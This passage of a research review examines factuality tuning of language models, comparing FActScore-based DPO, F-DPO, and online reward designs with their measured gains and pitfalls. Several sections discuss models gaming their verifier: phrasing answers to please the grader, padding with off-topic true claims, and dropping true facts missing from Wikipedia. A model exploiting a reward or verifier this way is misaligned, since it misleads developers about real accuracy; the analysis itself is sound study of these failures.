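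Precision depended heavily on how the consistency score was calculated. It fell from 84.0% to 69.3% when the program resampled only the names in a biography instead of asking a question about each claim. Using GPT-3.5 to decide which answers matched did worse than simple word matching (79.4%).

### Is the gain real?

FActScore's verifier both selected the preferred answers and graded the results, so the model could have learned to write what the verifier scores highly, whether or not it is true. The self-consistency results are evidence against this being the whole explanation. The model tuned on self-consistency preferences trained without the verifier's verdicts, and its FActScore on biographies still rose by more than 14 points.

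Tian and colleagues also paid people to count the facts and errors in answers from Llama-1 7B, before and after tuning on Wikipedia scores. (They didn't repeat this for Llama-2, the source of the headline results.)

| Answers checked | SFT only | After tuning | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, by people | 58.2% | 84.6% | 26 |
| Biographies, by FActScore | 66.9% | 92.1% | 25 |
| Medical, by people | 66.2% | 83.8% | 18 |
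| Medical, by FActScore | 53.4% | 80.6% | 27 |

The metric scored biographies about eight points too high both before and after tuning, so it shows the same gain as the human checks. It scored medical answers 13 points too low before tuning but only three points too low afterwards, so the human checks confirmed about two thirds of the measured gain. The remaining third is consistent with the model having also learned to phrase things in ways that the verifier accepts.

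That medical comparison is shaky, though. By FActScore, the same Llama-1 model gained only eight points on the full medical test, from 63.0% to 70.7%, compared with 27 on the sample that people checked. The sample must have been small or unusual, so the 18-point gain isn't a reliable estimate for medical questions in general. The human checkers also worked from the relevant Wikipedia article, so they could catch the verifier's errors but not gaps or mistakes in the article itself.

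Tuning also changed the style. GPT-4 judged the tuned model less conversational than the SFT model in 31 of 40 comparisons for Llama-1 and 21 of 32 for Llama-2. The tuned models' sentences are shorter and plainer, and some of their biographies give facts out of chronological order.

Tuning doesn't necessarily make a given biography more accurate. Asked about Gerwig again, the Llama-1 model tuned on Wikipedia scores left out the art school and gave her correct year of birth. But it also said that she was nominated for Best Actress for *Lady Bird*, in which she doesn't appear, and that she directed *Frances Ha* and *Mistress America*, which Noah Baumbach directed. By a hand count, nine or ten of the biography's fourteen claims are correct, about the same share as in the original.

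### Failure to carry over to new questions

In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether tuning a model on biographies makes it more accurate in general. They built about 2,700 pairs of biographies for each of two chat models, ranked the two biographies in each pair by FActScore, and trained the models with DPO and four related algorithms. The table gives the DPO results, as FActScores in the first two rows and accuracy in the others.

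| Test | Llama-2 7B Chat | Llama-3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 82.1% → 87.4% | 86.4% → 91.9% |
| Open-ended questions (FAVA) | 60.4% → 62.4% | 69.1% → 72.3% |
| Questions with a false premise | 23.0% → 36.2% | 82.9% → **56.0%** |
| Short factual questions | 68.1% → 65.1% | 74.3% → 70.2% |

One false-premise question is why Albert Einstein received the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics, which went to Niels Bohr. One short question is which languages Mila Kunis spoke as a child.

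Results outside biographies were mixed, although Yuan and colleagues describe them as uniformly poor. Long answers on other subjects improved by two or three points, roughly half the gain on biographies. Accuracy on short questions fell in all ten combinations of model and algorithm. On false premises, Llama-2 improved a lot and Llama-3 got much worse.

Their explanation is under-alignment, meaning that tuning barely changes how the model behaves on unfamiliar kinds of question. The alternative is over-alignment, in which the model learns an irrelevant feature of the training pairs, such as vagueness, and applies it everywhere. To tell the two apart, they fed the tuned model's answers to the untuned model one token at a time and counted the tokens that the two models ranked differently. Such tokens were almost three times as common in biographies as in FAVA answers.

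This is decent evidence of under-alignment on FAVA, where the scores moved little. But Yuan and colleagues ran the comparison on Llama-2 and did not include the false-premise or short questions. Llama-3's accuracy on false-premise questions fell by 27 points, and over-alignment seems to explain a change that large better than under-alignment does. Training a model to write confident biographies might well make it more likely to accept a question's premise, but nobody has tested this.

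The proposed fix gives the model feedback on individual facts. The researchers took claims from the biography pairs, asked the model many times whether each was true, and kept the claims on which its answers conflicted. They then paired a right answer with a wrong one on the same claim. Adding about 2,000 of these pairs raised Llama-3's average over the four tests from 72.6% to 76.2%, still below the 78.2% it had before any factuality tuning. Llama-3's FAVA score fell with all five algorithms. Llama-2's average rose from 62.8% to 65.1%, well above its original 58.4%.

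With more biography pairs, scores on biographies and FAVA soon levelled off, and accuracy on short questions dropped sharply. Outside biographies, Llama-2 did better with pairs that differed in factuality by 10 to 20 points than with pairs that differed by more.

### F-DPO: correcting ordinary preference data

Another approach, which Chaduvula and colleagues published as F-DPO in January 2026, starts from general preference data and corrects it where preference and accuracy conflict. GPT-4o-mini labels every answer in the dataset as factual ($h=0$) or hallucinated ($h=1$). If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, a program swaps them. In the example about Australia's capital, "Canberra" would become the preferred answer and the confident sentence about Sydney the rejected one.

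The second change is a margin in the DPO loss. With $\rho$ again standing for an answer's current probability divided by its probability before tuning,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w) - \beta\log\rho(y_l) - \beta\lambda\,\Delta h\big)\Big], \qquad \Delta h = h_l - h_w$$

After the swaps, $\Delta h$ is 1 when only the preferred answer is factual. Otherwise it is 0, and the loss is ordinary DPO. The main experiments use a very large margin, $\lambda = 100$. Ordinary DPO pushes less on a pair as the model learns to rank it correctly. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, F-DPO's push on a pair with $\Delta h = 1$ starts about twice as strong as ordinary DPO's and falls to half its initial strength only when the gap between the log ratios reaches 100. To reach that gap, the factual answer's odds against the false one would have to grow by a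 factor of $e^{100}$, so in practice the push never fades.

On Qwen3-8B, tuning with both label swapping and the margin reduced the share of answers judged hallucinated from 0.424 to 0.084, while standard DPO reduced it to 0.302. Swapping labels without the margin gave 0.280, and the margin without swapping gave 0.150, so most of the reduction came from the margin. The margin also helps when labels stay unswapped, because $\Delta h$ is −1 on a misordered pair, which makes the loss almost zero, and the model learns almost nothing from that pair.

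Averaged over all seven models, the rate fell from 22.0% to 11.6%. Gemma-2-2B's rate rose from 9.8% to 11.6%, but this was still lower than the 14.2% after standard DPO.

GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and judged the results, without looking anything up in either case. Its scores correlated at 0.8 with human scores on a sample, which is good, but the tuned models could still have learned its particular biases. When labelling the training data, it was also told to count vague, incomplete and unverifiable statements as hallucinated, so the labels covered more than factuality.

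The judging also seems to have covered more than factuality. In one test, a model wrote an enthusiastic opening for a guide to breaking into an agency's encrypted communications, and GPT-4o-mini gave it 1 out of 10 for factuality because the request was illegal and unethical. The F-DPO model declined and got 9. Some of the fall in the hallucination rate may therefore come from more refusals of harmful requests. GPT-4o-mini also rated 49% of the untuned Qwen3-8B's answers as inadequate in general, and 12% after F-DPO, so their faults were not limited to false statements.

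The improvement disappeared on a different set of prompts, AlpacaEval, where the same judge found hallucinations in 1.7% of the untuned Qwen3-8B's answers and 3.0% of the F-DPO model's. The best evidence for F-DPO comes from a test that didn't use GPT-4o-mini, the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. F-DPO raised Qwen2.5-14B's score on it from 50.0% to 58.5%, while standard DPO lowered it to 47.2%.

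### Rewards during training

The methods so far fix the preference pairs before DPO begins. In online reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training and a program scores each one. The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to a prompt from the model, then makes those that score above the group's average more probable and the others less probable. The scores therefore apply to the model's current answers, but the model also gets many more chances to find answers that score well for the wrong reasons.

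Developers had mostly used online training for mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. Factuality may have suffered. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, researchers at Meta found that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained in this way, had a factual precision of 44.7% over six test sets, compared with 55.0% for the related non-reasoning model DeepSeek-V3. They then trained Llama-3.1 8B with a reward for factuality. For an answer with $F$ supported claims out of $T$, the reward is

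$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda\log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{better than the untuned model's answer}]$$

The first term is nearly the factual precision, the second rewards detail, and the third adds a bonus if a language model prefers the answer to one from the untuned model. Malformed answers get −1. A faster version of VeriScore computed $F$ and $T$ in under five seconds per answer instead of two minutes.

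The table shows what happened when the researchers left terms out, averaged over the six test sets. GPT-4o judged the last column.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to untuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | **74.5%** | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
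| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | **54.4%** |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | **44.2** | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Without the relevance term, the model wrote more true claims and GPT-4o liked its answers less. Many of the extra claims were general statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, the model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. (Wildes is best known for defending John Lennon against deportation.)

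This follows from how the reward is calculated. Suppose that 30 of an answer's 40 claims are supported, so the first term is 30/41, or 0.73. Adding 20 true but irrelevant claims raises it to 50/61, or 0.82. With $\lambda = 0.01$ the detail term adds another 0.005, for a total gain of 0.093. That is less than the relevance bonus of 0.1, so the reward falls if the added claims make the answer lose the bonus. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the total gain is 0.138 and the reward rises even if the bonus is lost, which fits the drop in the last row.

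The paper's main model uses $\lambda = 0$, so its reward has no detail term. Its answers still contained 23% more supported claims than the untuned model's. One reason may be the 1 in the denominator, which the researchers added to avoid dividing by zero. With it, an answer with a single true claim scores only 0.5, while ten true claims score 0.91 and fifty score 0.98, so very short answers score lower even when the reward is for precision alone.

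DPO on pairs ranked by VeriScore reached almost the same precision as the main online model, 67.8%, but GPT-4o preferred its answers to the untuned model's only 37.8% of the time. This comparison makes online training look better than it is, because the DPO pairs were ranked without considering relevance. A fairer comparison is with the online model rewarded only for precision, which was about two points more precise and was preferred 43.5% of the time. Both training and evaluation used VeriScore's method, with different underlying models, and no people checked the results.

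### Adding recall to the reward

In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues at Baidu (2025) give the model a checklist of facts to cover. Before training, the untuned model answers each question eight times, a verifier checks the claims against a copy of Wikipedia, and the supported claims form the checklist. The researchers also train a small model on the supported and contradicted claims to estimate whether a new claim is true. During training, part of the reward comes from covering the checklist correctly and part from the small model's average estimate. Neither part of the reward needs a search, and scoring took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 for FActScore.

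The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B. Recall is $R_K$ with $K = 32$, measured on LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles. The last column comes from a judge's comparisons on LongFact.

| Reward | FActScore | Recall | Precision | Preferred to untuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 46.8% | 66.1% | 43.5% | – |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 67.8% | 42.4% | 95.0% |
| Truth estimate only | **69.6%** | 36.9% | **72.4%** | 36.8% |
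| Both | 61.2% | **68.1%** | 55.2% | 94.6% |

Rewarding only the truth estimate gave the best precision but nearly halved recall. The combined reward improved precision without that loss of recall. The judge's preferences are a poor guide to accuracy here. The judge preferred the checklist-only model 95% of the time, although that model was slightly less precise than the untuned one on both LongWiki and LongFact.

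In a second series, which started from an SFT model, Li and colleagues tested a much simpler reward, FActScore plus the number of claims, and it did about as well as their own method. Its F1@64 was 0.685 on LongFact, against 0.692 for their method, and 0.247 on Meta's human-verified questions, against 0.242. The checklist's main advantage over this reward may therefore be its speed.

Rewards for short answers can include a score for declining to answer. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0.1 for declining and nothing for a wrong answer. A model that maximized this reward would guess whenever it had more than a 10% chance of being right, so the incentive to decline is weak. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) extends the reward to the reasoning before an answer, using a language model to check whether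 the evidence supports each sentence of that reasoning.

### When a verifier's errors become the target

A verifier that wrongly passes as many claims as it wrongly fails can give an accurate average score, but it may still work poorly for training. Training depends on which of two answers scores higher, and errors on different claims don't cancel in that comparison. Random errors mostly slow training down, but systematic errors are worse because the model can raise its reward by writing whatever the verifier overrates.

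In some studies, tuning for factuality made answers shorter or reduced what they covered. The clearest case is the drop in recall when Li and colleagues rewarded only the truth estimate. Tuning on Tian and colleagues' self-consistency scores also produced shorter biographies. This isn't inevitable, since tuning on Wikipedia scores and Meta's precision-only reward both increased the number of supported claims. It can happen even when the verifier makes no mistakes. The fault lies in rewarding precision alone, which gives a short answer a perfect score if all its claims are supported.

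Meta's researchers also observed padding, but it consisted of general, off-topic information. Evaluators know that padding with claims as empty as "Gerwig is a person" inflates scores, but so far it has only been predicted as a problem in training.

The evidence here doesn't show directly that training penalizes true facts missing from the reference, but there is a strong argument that it does. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, of which Wikipedia supports seven. Two of the others are false, and one is true but missing from Wikipedia, like Hibo Wardere's memoir. Dropping either a false claim or the unsupported true one raises the measured precision from 70% to 78%, so training discourages both equally. The true facts lost would mostly be about obscure subjects, where Wikipedia has the most gaps. Neither FActScore nor checkers who rely on the same Wikipedia article would detect the loss,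 because by their standard the answer has improved.

Some designs reduce the risk. Li and colleagues leave undecided claims out of the data for their truth estimate, so the small model doesn't learn to treat an unmentioned fact as false. The missing memoir still couldn't be on the checklist, but mentioning it would be penalised less. F-DPO does the opposite by instructing GPT-4o-mini to label anything unverifiable as a hallucination.

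Combining verifiers helps only when they make different mistakes. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, warn that even the best automatic metrics can penalize accurate summaries. They score pairs of summaries with two metrics and keep only the pairs on which the metrics agree. They also choose summaries with nearly the same wording, so the model has few differences in style or length to learn from. Requiring agreement suits summarization, where the source document contains everything a faithful summary may include. With Wikipedia as the reference, two verifiers would reject the memoir, and their agreement would make the wrong label look more reliable.

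An evaluator could measure the damage fairly simply by collecting true claims that a model makes before tuning and that Wikipedia lacks, confirming them from other sources, and counting how many the model still makes afterwards. If the model dropped a larger share of these claims than of Wikipedia-supported claims about equally obscure people, it would have learned which facts Wikipedia omits as well as which it contains.
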